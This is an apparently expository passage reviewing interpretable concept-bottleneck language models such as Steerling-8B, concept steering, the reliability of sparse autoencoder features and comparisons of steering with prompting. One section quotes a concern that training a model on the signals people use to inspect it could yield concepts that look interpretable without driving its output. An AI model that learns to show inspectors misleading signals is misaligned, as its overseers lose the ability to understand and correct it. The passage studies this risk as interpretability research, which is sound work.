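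*A Probabilistic Hard Concept Bottleneck for Steerable Generative Models* (Martínez-García, Vazquez Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) argues against using probabilities such as 0.73 as concept values. A model could encode unrelated information, such as hair colour, in the difference between 0.73 and 0.74. A hard concept, which is either on or off, allows less of this leakage. However, an on/off variable cannot by itself express how broad a smile should be.

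Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CoCo-Bot* that the unknown channel undermines interpretability, because the model can use it to carry whatever the named concepts miss. Their model passes all information through explicit concepts. Image quality suffered when Ismail and colleagues removed the channel, which shows why others have kept it.

### Labels for a trillion tokens

All these experiments used images, and data sets of faces and birds come with ready-made labels. Text usually lacks such labels, and Ismail and colleagues noted that it is unclear what the concepts for text should be. A language model learns from more than a trillion tokens about every subject, which is too many to label by hand, so Madsen and colleagues had language models label them, using a system they call Atlas.

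They started with a sample of 6.6 million documents, including web pages, scientific papers, mathematics and code, and cut them into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. Mistral-Small-3.1, a language model with 24 billion weights, wrote 10 to 15 tags for a typical chunk, describing its subject, purpose and tone. This gave about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.

Software then sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters by meaning, grouping "missing pet", "missing pet incident" and "missing dog", for example. The researchers discarded about 17,000 clusters whose tags did not fit together well, had Mistral-Small name and describe the rest, and merged near-duplicates. The final library has 33,732 concepts, including some added labels for tone, demographic groups and topics related to alignment.

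A smaller model learned to assign these concepts to new text and labelled the whole training corpus of about 11 billion chunks. Its labels are rough. A language-model judge rated the relevance of labels on chunks the smaller model had not seen in training, and the average was 2.94 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present.

Most concepts in the library describe what a text is about. Science accounts for 38% of the library, technology and the social sciences for 15% each, and only about 80 concepts describe tone. Someone who wants to adjust the style of a letter can therefore choose from only a small part of the library.

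### How the concepts add up to a prediction

Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model, fills in text in blocks of 64 tokens. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because a concept usually takes several words to express. The concept module sits between the last layer and the output rows, and divides the final hidden state into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *r*

The first part, *k*, comes from the known concepts, meaning those in the library. Each has an embedding of 4,096 numbers, and *k* is the sum of these embeddings, each multiplied by the predicted probability of its concept. The second part, *u*, is a similar sum over 101,196 unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual *r* is whatever remains of *h* after subtracting the other two. Since each logit is a product with *h*, it splits in the same way:

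ℓ(*y*) = *k* · *W*(*y*) + *u* · *W*(*y*) + *r* · *W*(*y*)

In the letter-opening example, *h* was (1, 2), and the output rows were (1, 0) for "Dear" and (0, 1) for "Hi". Suppose formal tone is the only active known concept. Its embedding is (2, 0) and its probability is 0.4, so *k* is (0.8, 0). Let *u* be (0.1, 1.5) and *r* be (0.1, 0.5). The logit of "Dear" is then 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1, and most of it comes from formal tone. The logit of "Hi" is 0 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, and no known concept contributes to it.

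The split is exact only because the residual makes up any difference. One could divide the hidden states of any language model this way, using arbitrary vectors for *k* and *u*. The important quantity is how much of each prediction passes through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues measure this by adding the absolute values of the three terms and taking the share that comes from *k* and *u* together. In the example, the share is 90% for "Dear" and 75% for "Hi". For Steerling-8B, it averages 88%, and 89% after fine-tuning on instructions. Because the share includes unknown concepts, a high share does not mean that a prediction depends mainly on named ones, as the figures for "Hi" show.

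Several parts of the training push predictions into the concepts:

- A concept loss compares the predicted concepts with the labels. Since a label applies to a whole chunk, the loss uses the probability that the concept appears at least once among the chunk's masked tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, this is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.78.
- A reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to match whatever the correct known concepts leave unexplained, which makes the residual small.
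- An independence loss penalises *k* and *u* if they rise and fall together across tokens. It would detect the duplicate in (*s*, 0) and (0, *s*), which the orthogonality loss for images misses.

During part of the training, the researchers also removed the residual at random and sometimes replaced the predicted concepts with the labelled ones. Replacing the concepts discourages the model from using a concept's probability to carry other information. Late in training, the researchers limited each prediction to the 32 strongest known and 128 strongest unknown concepts, so that a person trying to understand it has at most 160 to examine.

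### Turning concepts up and down

To amplify a concept, the software takes its embedding, scales it to length 1 to get a direction *e*, and adds it to the hidden state at every masked position:

*h* ← *h* + γ*e*

The software adds the vector at every layer from a chosen one onwards, so the effect builds up on the way to the output. The steering strength γ differs between concepts because some directions affect the logits more than others. The software sets γ by dividing a fixed target by the largest product of *e* with any output row. With a target of 2 and the rows from the example, the direction (1, 0) has a largest product of 1 and gets a strength of 2, while (0.6, 0.8) has a largest product of 0.8 and gets 2.5. This makes strengths more comparable, but the calculation leaves out how the layers before the output change the added vector.

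Suppressing a concept takes more care, because subtracting its contribution from each logit also promotes words to which it contributed negatively. Suppose a concept for academic publishing has a product of 0.8 with the output row for "journal" and −0.5 with the one for "problem". Subtracting twice the product lowers the logit of "journal" by 1.6 but raises that of "problem" by 1, which multiplies the odds of "problem" against a neutral word by 2.7. Madsen and colleagues observed this with a real publishing concept, where plain subtraction promoted unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints".

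Their solution is a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

ℓ(*y*) ← ℓ(*y*) − *s* · max(0, *e* · *W*(*y*))

Here *s* sets the strength of the suppression. If *s* is 2, the logit of "journal" still falls by 1.6, but the logit of "problem" stays the same. Suppression in Steerling-8B combines this step with a negative push on the hidden states at earlier layers. The gate does not apply to that push, so some unrelated words may still become more likely.

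Generative models could be controlled without prompts before Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues write that this "is not possible in other existing models", but they also call adding a direction to hidden states "a well-established technique" and cite several post-hoc methods that do it, including steering vectors and sparse autoencoders. Golden Gate Claude is one example. Amplification in Steerling-8B is the same operation, but post-hoc methods have to estimate the direction, while Steerling-8B already has it among its weights. The model uses that direction in every prediction where the concept is active, so it should respond well to amplification.

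### Steerling-8B did not respond well at first

Madsen and colleagues tested this at the end of pretraining with 72 randomly chosen concepts. For each, the model continued a fixed opening for 128 tokens. Mistral-Small then rated the continuation from 0 to 2 for how clearly it expressed the concept, and again from 0 to 2 for how fluent and coherent it was. The researchers combined the average ratings, *c* for concept and *q* for quality, into a harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

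harmonic mean = 2 / (1/*c* + 1/*q*)

For comparison, they also put the concept's name and description in the prompt instead of steering. They tested steering again after mid-training, a further stage of training.

| Stage and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After pretraining, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
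| After pretraining, internal steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, internal steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

In the first test, internal steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting, but the text was much worse, and prompting had the higher overall score. About a third of the concepts did not become active in the concept module at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues explain that pretraining had not included added directions, so the model had not learned how to respond to them. Giving a concept its own variable was therefore not enough to make the model steerable with it.

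In four short phases near the beginning of mid-training, they taught the model to respond to added concepts. They prepared a data set of about 400 million tokens, with concept labels for individual tokens, and added a concept's direction wherever its label appeared. One loss trained the concept module to register the added concept, and another trained the model to give a high probability to words typical of that concept.

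A smaller experiment isolates the effect of these phases. Two models had 10 billion tokens of mid-training on the same data, one with steering phases and one without. The harmonic mean rose from 1.020 before mid-training to 1.189 with the phases and 1.088 without them, so ordinary mid-training also helped. The two models scored almost the same on general benchmarks. The final model, after 150 billion tokens, reached only 1.148. It had a different mix of data, and most of its training came after the steering phases, which may have weakened their effect.

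The final score for internal steering is still slightly below the 1.156 that prompting achieved before mid-training. Madsen and colleagues did not report a score for prompting after mid-training, but it may have improved too, since the model improved on every general benchmark they used. They also reported no steering scores for the instruction-tuned version, which most people would want to use and which was fine-tuned without the steering losses.

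Mistral-Small had named most of the concepts before it rated the results, so it may detect them too readily. Its two ratings also do not measure whether stronger steering makes a concept proportionally stronger, or whether steering adds other concepts to the text.

### What the concept module costs

In Steerling-8B, the concept module accounts for about 4% of the weights. Most of these are for the known concepts. Each known concept needs 4,096 weights to detect it and another 4,096 for its embedding, which comes to about 276 million for all of them. With the same concept library, the module's share would fall below 1% in the largest models. But Madsen and colleagues hope to reach millions of concepts. With the present design, a million known concepts would need about 8.2 billion weights, as many as all of Steerling-8B, although one could compress them as the researchers already do for the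 unknown concepts.

The effect on performance is harder to determine. Madsen and colleagues trained many smaller models with and without the concept module, including both left-to-right and diffusion models, using computing budgets that varied about a thousandfold. They then fitted curves relating loss to training computation. They conclude that the module shifts these curves by a small, fixed amount, so the penalty does not grow with scale. Measures of interpretability, including the share of predictions that passes through the concepts, improved with scale.

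At face value, the concept models even scale better, because their loss falls faster as computation increases. The researchers attribute this to the fixed size of the library, which makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million weights. The smallest concept models therefore do unusually badly, and the larger ones seem to improve quickly. This bias makes the curves difficult to extrapolate. For diffusion models with concepts, the 90% interval for the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data runs from about 0.1 to 2.5. Steerling-8B's actual loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 that the best fit predicted.

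On seven general benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 before instruction tuning. Six openly available models of similar size, including Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, averaged 57.8, and the best of them scored 67.3. Steerling-8B beat two of the six, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek 7B. All six used 2 to 16 times as much computation for training as Steerling-8B. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 on six benchmarks and five comparable models averaged 45.4.

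These comparisons cannot separate any loss in performance caused by the concept module from the effects of other differences. The models differ in data and computation, and Madsen and colleagues report that they made two ordinary mistakes in pretraining. They used too little mathematics and code, and they masked too many tokens late in the run. A fair test would require a second model of the same size, trained on the same data without the module.

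How much accuracy a model loses also depends on how strict the bottleneck is. In a model with about 1.5 billion weights, the researchers tried removing the residual, so that every prediction had to pass through known and unknown concepts. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, fell from about 36% to about 31%, where guessing would give 25%. They kept the residual, so part of each prediction is still not explained by any concept.

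This approach is also less flexible, because the developers fix the list of known concepts before training, and adding one later requires labelling more text and training further. A user who wants a concept that is not on the list can look for a similar one among the unknown concepts, use a post-hoc method, or write a prompt.

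## How can you tell whether a variable means what its label says?

Someone who picks "formal tone" from a model's list of concepts relies on the name. Madsen and colleagues therefore define a concept as a model variable paired with a description that a person reads. The variable, such as an activation or an embedding, is one that helps produce the output and that software can modify. In their library, the description consists of a short label, a one-sentence explanation and a set of characteristic words.

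A variable and its label are created separately. For Steerling-8B, language models wrote the labels first, and training then produced variables to go with them. With a sparse autoencoder, the variables come first and are labeled later. In both cases, a variable may have no effect on the output or may encode something other than its label.

### Five conditions

Madsen and colleagues list five conditions that a model's explanations should meet. The examples in the table come from the letter-opening model with a concept bottleneck, in which formal tone contributed 0.8 to the logit of "Dear".

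| Condition | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variable is part of the computation that produces the output | The model adds the embedding for formal tone to the state from which it computes the logit of "Dear" |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts the effect of an intervention before anyone carries it out | Removing formal tone lowers the logit of "Dear" by 0.8 |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for the intervention | A person sets formality to a value that occurred in training, and not to ten times the maximum |
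| Interpretation | The description matches what the variable encodes | The variable responds to formal tone and not to legal topics |
| Coverage | The variables account for at least a chosen share of the prediction, and the developer reports the rest | Concepts supply 90% of the prediction of "Dear" and the residual 10% |

Agreement has an exact form. If Δℓ is the change in a logit that an intervention causes, and Δ̂ℓ is the change that the explanation implies, then the two may differ by at most a chosen tolerance ξ:

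|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

Madsen and colleagues group nativeness, agreement and validity under causal faithfulness, which means that the explanation correctly describes what the variable does in the computation. Interpretation and coverage fall under semantic faithfulness, which means that the description fits the variable and the described variables matter for the output. All five criteria depend on which interventions are tested, so a model can meet them for one kind of edit and fail them for another.

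A variable can be causally faithful and still have a misleading label. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" variable that also encodes gender, a problem called leakage. Suppose that switching this variable on adds 0.5 to the logit of "match" and 0.3 to the logit of "he". Software can predict both changes exactly, so agreement is perfect. But a person who switches on "sports" in a story about a tennis club also multiplies the odds of "he" relative to a neutral word by about 1.35, and could not have known this from the label.

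Leakage also distorts readings. If a variable labelled "sports" is 0.9 for reports on men's football and 0.7 for reports on women's football that are equally about sports, it is a poor measure of how much a text is about sports. Comparing texts that match in the labelled concept but differ in something else can reveal leakage, but only for the differences that someone thought to test.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

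A common way to look for a concept in a finished model is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the hidden states whether the concept is present. If the probe is accurate, the hidden states contain that information, but the model may not use it.

To see why, suppose we add a third number to the hidden states of the letter-opening model, which is 1 if the letter is addressed to a doctor and 0 otherwise. A probe can use this number to predict without error whether the recipient is a doctor. But if every output row has a zero in third place, the number adds nothing to any logit, so changing it has no effect on the greeting.

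Large models also seem to contain information they don't use. Madsen and colleagues cite studies in which probes were highly accurate on randomised embeddings, and others in which probes detected features that the model carried along from its token embeddings but did not use. Researchers can limit how much a probe can learn by itself, or delete the information and check whether the model's predictions change. Madsen and colleagues accept that these precautions prevent some false discoveries, but they don't think the precautions are enough to show that a model uses the information it contains. Deletion does at least test for use, as long as it removes nothing else.

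### How reliable are sparse autoencoder features?

If a sparse autoencoder found the variables that a model uses, training it again from a different random seed should give the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on several language models. In an autoencoder with 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the hidden states, not a complete list of what the model uses.

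In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, a small, older language model, and looked for each feature of one autoencoder in the other 95. They counted a feature as found if its direction was within about 46 degrees of the original. On average, features reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders, but few were close to that average, since many reappeared nearly every time and a smaller group almost never did. The 75% figure is not directly comparable with the 30% for Llama because the models and autoencoder sizes differ.

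Removing stable features also did much more damage to the rebuilt hidden states and the model's predictions than removing unstable ones. Unstable features are active less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features.

As a group, however, the unstable features filled roughly the same region of the space of hidden states in every run, so they are not just noise. Each run divided that region differently, much as one can recode the portraits' smile and brightness as two mixtures without changing the pictures. Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable autoencoder by pooling features from several runs and keeping those that recurred most often, and it rebuilt the hidden states almost as well. A feature that recurs does not depend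 on the luck of one training run, but people could still give it the wrong label.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, examined whether the usual tests can identify a correct set of features. They first made artificial data from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. They gave four types of autoencoder the correct number of features, both in total and active at once. All four captured about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost exclusively the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

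Nobody knows the true directions in real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with versions in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values. The table shows results for one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B. The probing test measures how well the single best feature detects a concept such as sentiment (guessing would score 0.5). The editing test changes one fact and checks whether others stay the same. For instance, the model should say that Paris is in Japan but still answer that people there speak French.

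| Autoencoder | Variation captured | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random starting values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Feature detectors fixed at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

One language model wrote a label for each feature based on the texts that activated it most, and another used the label to predict which of 100 texts would activate the feature. The predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained autoencoder and 88% for the one with nearly random directions.

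No single baseline in Korznikov and colleagues' paper matches trained autoencoders in every column, although they write that their baselines "match" them. Across all the models and layers they tested, the trained version was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The nearly random directions could also change more than their name suggests, because they only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their starting values, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Such a direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a meaningful one at right angles to its start. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduces this to about 0.3, and with that limit the editing score was 0.68 and the probing score 0.64.

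Korznikov and colleagues present the experiment as a criticism of the tests, and it does not show that autoencoders learn nothing. The result for descriptions is the most troubling for anyone who relies on labels, because a description can predict when a feature is active almost equally well whether or not training could freely change the feature's direction.

A correct description of when a feature is active may also reveal little about what the feature does. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, examined 65,536 features of an autoencoder for CLIP's image encoder. They scored each feature's interpretability by how well its activity matched a named concept. To score its steerability, they set the feature to a fixed value while a model that answers questions about images described a blank white picture in one word, then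 measured how similar that word was to the feature's label.

Only 19% of the features scored above average on both interpretability and steerability, while 36% scored below average on both. Because the cut-offs are averages, these shares do not show how many features would be good enough for a given purpose. The weak relationship between the two scores is more informative. Of the features with above-average interpretability, 49% also had above-average steerability, compared with 41% of the rest. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also reports a gap between interpretability and usefulness for steering in models of several sizes.

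Kulkarni and colleagues respond by deleting the features with the lowest combined scores and adding a small concept bottleneck for concepts the user specifies. This raised interpretability by 32% and steerability by 14.5% on average. The method also helps with missing concepts. The original autoencoder had no feature for 27–45% of the concepts in two lists related to its training pictures.

### Does successful steering prove the label right?

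Steering directly tests whether a variable affects a model's output. If adding a direction to the model's activations makes its letters more formal, that direction affects formality, but the model may represent formality in a different one, because other directions can have the same effect.

People must be able to read a control variable as well as set it, and successful steering is evidence only that they can set it. In the letter-opening model with the extra number for doctors, adding (1, 0, 0) to the hidden state raises the logit of "Dear" by 1. Adding (1, 0, 5) has the same effect because the output ignores the third number, so no experiment on the greetings can distinguish the two vectors. They can give different results when someone reads the model by taking each vector's dot product with the hidden state. For a hidden state of (1, 2, 0), both dot products are 1. For a letter to a doctor,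 with a hidden state of (1, 2, 1), the first vector gives 1 and the second gives 6.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general version of this argument. For a small steering strength α, the change in the logits is approximately

Δℓ ≈ α*Jv*

where *v* is the steering vector and *J* is a table of how strongly each logit responds to each number in the hidden state. If some direction *v*₀ has no effect, so that *Jv*₀ = 0, then *J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv*. One can add any multiple of *v*₀, so infinitely many vectors steer the model in the same way.

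The proof depends on the linear approximation and on the existence of directions with no effect. A direction with exactly zero effect on every logit may not exist, because a vocabulary usually has many more tokens than a hidden state has numbers. Directions with very little effect are more plausible, and the experiments suggest that they are common. Venkatesh and Kurapath computed steering vectors for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, in a Llama model and a Qwen model, then added random directions at right angles to each vector. The average shift in trait scores over ten such directions was less than 0.2 standard deviations in every case, which researchers conventionally call negligible. In a test with 50 directions, the average shift was slightly above that threshold for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama.

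They also computed vectors in two different ways, from the difference between averages and from the direction in which hidden states vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.54, but the texts they produced differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This small difference is weak evidence that the vectors have the same effect, because both texts were steered and the difference would also be small if neither vector had changed the sentiment much.

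Steering is more useful for refuting a variable's label than for confirming it. Durmus and colleagues increased a feature labelled as gender bias awareness and the model became more biased, which showed that the label was misleading. A result that fits the label still leaves other explanations open. Checking the variable's values on new texts, and whether unrelated attributes stay the same during steering, can rule out some of them.

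### Checking the labels of built-in variables

A built-in concept is labeled before training, but training may still fail to make the variable match its label. For Steerling-8B, the labels themselves may not make sense to people, because language models named the concepts in the Atlas library and can give a plausible name to a meaningless group of words.

Madsen and colleagues tested this with human annotators. For each concept, they listed the words that were unusually frequent in text with that label, measured by

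lift = *P*(word | concept) / *P*(word)

If "goalkeeper" makes up one word in 1,000 in texts about football and one in 100,000 overall, its lift is 100. In the first phase, nine annotators saw only the word lists for 100 concepts. They thought of a name for each list and rated how clearly its words formed a recognisable concept. They gave 55% of the lists a 4 or 5 out of 5, and 17% a 1 or 2.

In the second phase, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts, without knowing where each name came from.

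| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another annotator | 3.50 |
| Different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| Neighbouring concept in the library's subject classification | 2.08 |

The Atlas names did better than those written by people, so the language models seem to name word lists well. But the lists came from the training text, and the annotators never saw anything that Steerling-8B computed. So the study supports the descriptions but doesn't show whether the model's variables match them.

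Two other measures examine the variables themselves. To check alignment, Madsen and colleagues multiplied a concept's embedding by the output rows to find the tokens it promotes most, then had a language model rate how well these tokens fitted the label. The average rating after mid-training was 3.77 out of 5. This is the most direct evidence that the labels are broadly right, but it covers only the top tokens. For the "sports" variable, these might include "match" and "goal" but not "he", even if the variable also promotes "he" to a lesser degree.

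The other measure is the concept loss on text held back from training, which was only 0.002. This is an average over all 33,732 concepts, and nearly all of them are absent from any given chunk of text. Suppose a chunk has eight labels, about the average in the sample used to check the labelling model. A module that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002. We therefore can't tell much from the rounded figure about how well the variables detect their concepts.

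Neither measure tests for leakage. Replacing predicted concepts with labelled ones guards against it, but the researchers gradually stopped doing this in mid-training because users' texts come without labels and the model has to work from its own predictions. After that, training the model to predict tokens well could push additional information into the concept variables.

The unknown concepts also need labels, which people can add after training based on the tokens that each concept promotes most, according to Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026). For example, the company found a concept for British spellings and another for the word "you" in six languages. A language model rated known and unknown concepts as similarly clear, though the unknown ones were less coherent on a score calculated from the model's own representations. Guide Labs also argues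 that post-hoc methods cannot fully resolve the ambiguity in how to split up hidden states. Labels added to the unknown concepts after training need the same checks as a sparse autoencoder's labels.

### Could the concepts be decoration?

The forum post *Steerling-8B* describes the model of that name as a diffusion model with what amounts to a sparse autoencoder before the output, trained to match labelled concepts. The post raises the concern that this design could make the model look interpretable "without the attributed concepts actually having causal effect". It calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the signals that people use to inspect it. A model trained this way might learn to produce the right signals while relying on other computations to produce its output.

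Splitting each logit exactly into its concepts' contributions helps answer part of this question. In the letter-opening example, if software raises the probability of formal tone from 0.4 to 0.9 and changes nothing else, formal tone's contribution to the logit of "Dear" rises from 0.8 to 1.8, so the logit rises by exactly 1. Anyone inspecting the model could see if a concept did nothing, because its contribution would be zero.

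But "everything else" includes the residual, which does not stay fixed in normal use. The residual makes up any difference between the concepts and the hidden state, so the output rows receive the same hidden state whatever the concept module predicts. The concepts therefore describe the prediction without determining it. If the module had predicted formal tone at 0.9, the residual's contribution would have dropped from 0.1 to −0.9, and the logit of "Dear" would still be 1. A sparse autoencoder has the same property if one adds its error back, so the forum post's comparison holds.

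The training method provides a better reply to the objection that the model may make little use of its concepts. Madsen and colleagues randomly removed the residual, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% in mid-training, so that the model had to predict tokens from the concepts alone. The average concept share of 88% suggests that the model did learn to rely on them, though this figure includes the unknown concepts. A more direct test would be to remove the residual from the finished model, and then the unknown concepts as well, and measure how much worse its predictions become.

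Even a good result would apply only to the last step of the computation. If the model writes "Dear" because formal tone is active, the split does not show why formal tone became active. The layers before the concept module remain as hard to interpret as those of any other model, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

### Does the exactness cover steering?

When Steerling-8B's software amplifies a concept, it adds a vector that the layers before the concept module then transform, and this may activate other concepts. The exact split can describe the steered prediction afterwards, but it gives no exact formula for predicting the change in advance, which agreement requires. Finding out how far the predicted and actual changes differ would require measurements.

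In one step of suppression, the software subtracts an amount directly from the logits, so the effect of that step is known exactly. This is true for only one prediction, because once a different token is in the text, all later predictions depend on it.

Validity is also only partly assured. The steering phases in mid-training exposed the model to added directions. In a trial run with these phases, the model learned to activate the target concept after a single addition at strength 1.

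However, users can make edits that differ from those in training. During the steering phases, the software added a concept's direction only at tokens that already expressed the concept, but in use it adds the direction at every masked position, even where the concept does not fit. Users can also suppress a concept or combine several, while the steering losses rewarded only a stronger presence of a single target concept. The edits closest to training therefore amplify one concept in a text where it would be natural anyway. Making a recipe sound like a legal contract may put the model in a state that never occurred in training.

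## How does changing an internal variable differ from prompting and fine-tuning?

Someone who wants a recipe to sound like a legal contract can ask for that in a prompt, fine-tune the model on recipes in legal language, or change a variable inside the model. In a prompt, they supply words, and the model's computation determines which hidden states those words change and by how much. In fine-tuning, they supply examples or a reward that scores outputs, and training determines which weights to adjust. To change an internal variable, they specify the variable and an amount, such as "legal language" at a strength of 4.

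The prompt does not specify how legal the recipe should sound. The fine-tuning examples do not specify which of their common features the model should learn, so if all the legal recipes are long, the model may also learn to write long recipes. The intervention sets a number inside the model, such as a strength of 4, but the person still has to find out how that changes the text.

### Eight criteria

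Ostermann and colleagues rate the methods on eight criteria, based on published studies. A plus means studies commonly demonstrate the quality, and a minus means they regularly report it as a weakness. A zero means the evidence is mixed or thin, or the result depends on the task. In the table, small-scale fine-tuning refers to methods such as low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which train a small set of added numbers and leave the original weights unchanged.

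| Criterion | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | Small-scale fine-tuning | Difference-in-means | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (stable results on similar inputs) | 0 | + | + | + | 0 |
| Generalization (works in new settings) | 0 | + | + | 0 | + |
| Specificity (leaves other behaviour alone) | 0 | − | 0 | + | + |
| Compute efficiency | + | − | + | + | − |
| Data efficiency | + | − | 0 or − | + | − |
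| Composability (several changes work together) | + | − | + | 0 | 0 |
| Usability (easy to apply and check) | + | − | − | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | + | − | + | + | + |

Prompting and difference-in-means both get five pluses. Prompting is easier to use and better for combining requests, while difference-in-means is more reliable and specific. Full fine-tuning gets pluses only for reliability and generalization. Ostermann and colleagues recommend updating the weights for broad, permanent changes, prompting for quick experiments, and steering for temporary or context-specific changes.

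The ratings are presented as "indicative rather than definitive", and some of the comparisons are uneven. Prompting gets a zero for reliability because results vary with the phrasing, formatting and order of examples. Difference-in-means gets a plus because it works consistently on texts similar to those used to compute the vector. A fairer comparison would also recompute the vector from different examples, which is the closest equivalent to rewording a prompt.

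The plus for specificity rests partly on tests of general knowledge, where adding a steering vector lowered scores by only 2–4%. These tests do not measure whether related concepts also change. When Durmus and colleagues increased a feature for anti-abortion views, the model's answers about immigration changed too. Ostermann and colleagues themselves list side effects from overlapping concepts as an open problem.

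For composability, they give prompting a plus because people can put several instructions in one prompt. The model may not follow them all, however, and Chang and colleagues found larger errors when a request asked for text that was both harder and less formal. Steering vectors get a zero because they interfere with each other unless they are nearly at right angles to one another.

The evidence on usability is the thinnest. Ostermann and colleagues write that researchers have not explored it enough for a structured evaluation of steering. Their keyword search of conference abstracts from 2025 also found more research on prompting overall, with 1,795 abstracts mentioning prompting and 188 mentioning steering.

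A method's reversibility depends on whether it overwrites the weights, so it hardly needs experiments to establish it. The minus for full fine-tuning applies only if the developer has not kept a copy of the old weights. The numbers for data efficiency are firmer. Difference-in-means can work with two pairs of contrasting prompts, but a stable vector takes about 80 to 100 pairs, and adding more helps little.

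### A prompt as a change in hidden states

The ratings treat the routes as separate methods, but a prompt also affects the output by changing hidden states. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measure this change directly. They have a model write a reply to a prompt that contains an extra instruction, such as one to flatter the user. They then run the model over the same reply with the instruction removed from the prompt, and subtract the second set of hidden states from the first. For the *i*-th token of the reply,

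*h*ᵢ (with the instruction) = *h*ᵢ (without it) + Δᵢ

In the letter-opening example, the request for formality changed the hidden state from (1, 2) to (3, 2), so Δ was (2, 0). Adding the steering vector (1, 0) at a strength of 2 made the same change.

Whether one constant steering vector can replace a prompt throughout a reply depends on two assumptions:

- All the changes Δᵢ lie along a single direction *z*, so that Δᵢ = *c*ᵢ*z* for some number *c*ᵢ.
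- The changes have the same size at every token.

Suppose the first assumption holds for the letter, and *c* is 2 at the greeting, 0.1 at the recipient's name and 1.5 at the start of the next sentence. A constant vector with the average strength of 1.2 would be too weak at the greeting and twelve times too strong at the name.

Heyman and Vandeputte found that real prompts behave much like this. In a Llama model with 3 billion weights, an instruction to flatter changed the hidden states strongly at some tokens and barely at others. The changes were largest at sentence markers and at "branching points", where the reply could become more or less flattering. They found similar patterns in other models and for other traits, so the second assumption is wrong for these prompts.

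Their own method keeps the single direction but computes a separate strength for each token from its hidden state:

*h*′ = *h* + α · max(0, *w* · *h* + *b*) · *z*

The person chooses α, and training determines *w*, *b* and *z* so that the changes imitate those a prompt causes. In tests, this generally worked better than using a constant vector in a single layer.

The first assumption also fails for some instructions. "Include two sections" and "answer in three sections" differ in the number of sections, which a single direction for "sections" does not specify. Several other formatting instructions changed the hidden states in ways that a single direction could not reproduce.

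Heyman and Vandeputte measured how closely steering resembles prompting by comparing the changes that each makes to the hidden states. They scaled the error so that no steering gives an error of 1. Adding a constant vector in one layer gave an error above 1 in that layer, so the steered states resembled the prompted ones less than the unsteered states did. The error fell below 1 in later layers, which suggests that the model partly corrects for the crude change. From layer 10 onwards, the best version of their method, which intervenes in every layer, had a lower error than a second prompt with the same meaning.

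### Why one vector cannot replace every prompt

Adding a vector is a poor substitute for a prompt that changes which question the model answers. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave models the same texts or pictures with two different prompts, such as one asking for the topic of a story and another asking for the emotion it expressed. They then looked for the simplest mathematical operation that turns the hidden states under the first prompt into those under the second.

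The simplest operation tested adds the same vector to every hidden state, as constant steering does. This shifts all the hidden states equally, so the distances between them stay the same. If two sad stories, one about work and one about sport, are far apart when the prompt asks for the topic, they will still be far apart after the shift. To group stories by emotion instead, the model has to bring these two closer together and move happy stories about work away from sad ones.

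Cheng and Kriegeskorte also tried rotating and uniformly scaling the points, and stretching them by different amounts along separate axes. Finally, they tried a general linear map plus a shift, which can mix all the numbers in a hidden state. They fitted each operation on some of the texts or pictures and tested it on others. Shifts, rotations and uniform scaling accounted for much of the change in the hidden states, but only the general linear map came close to reproducing how the second prompt grouped the items.

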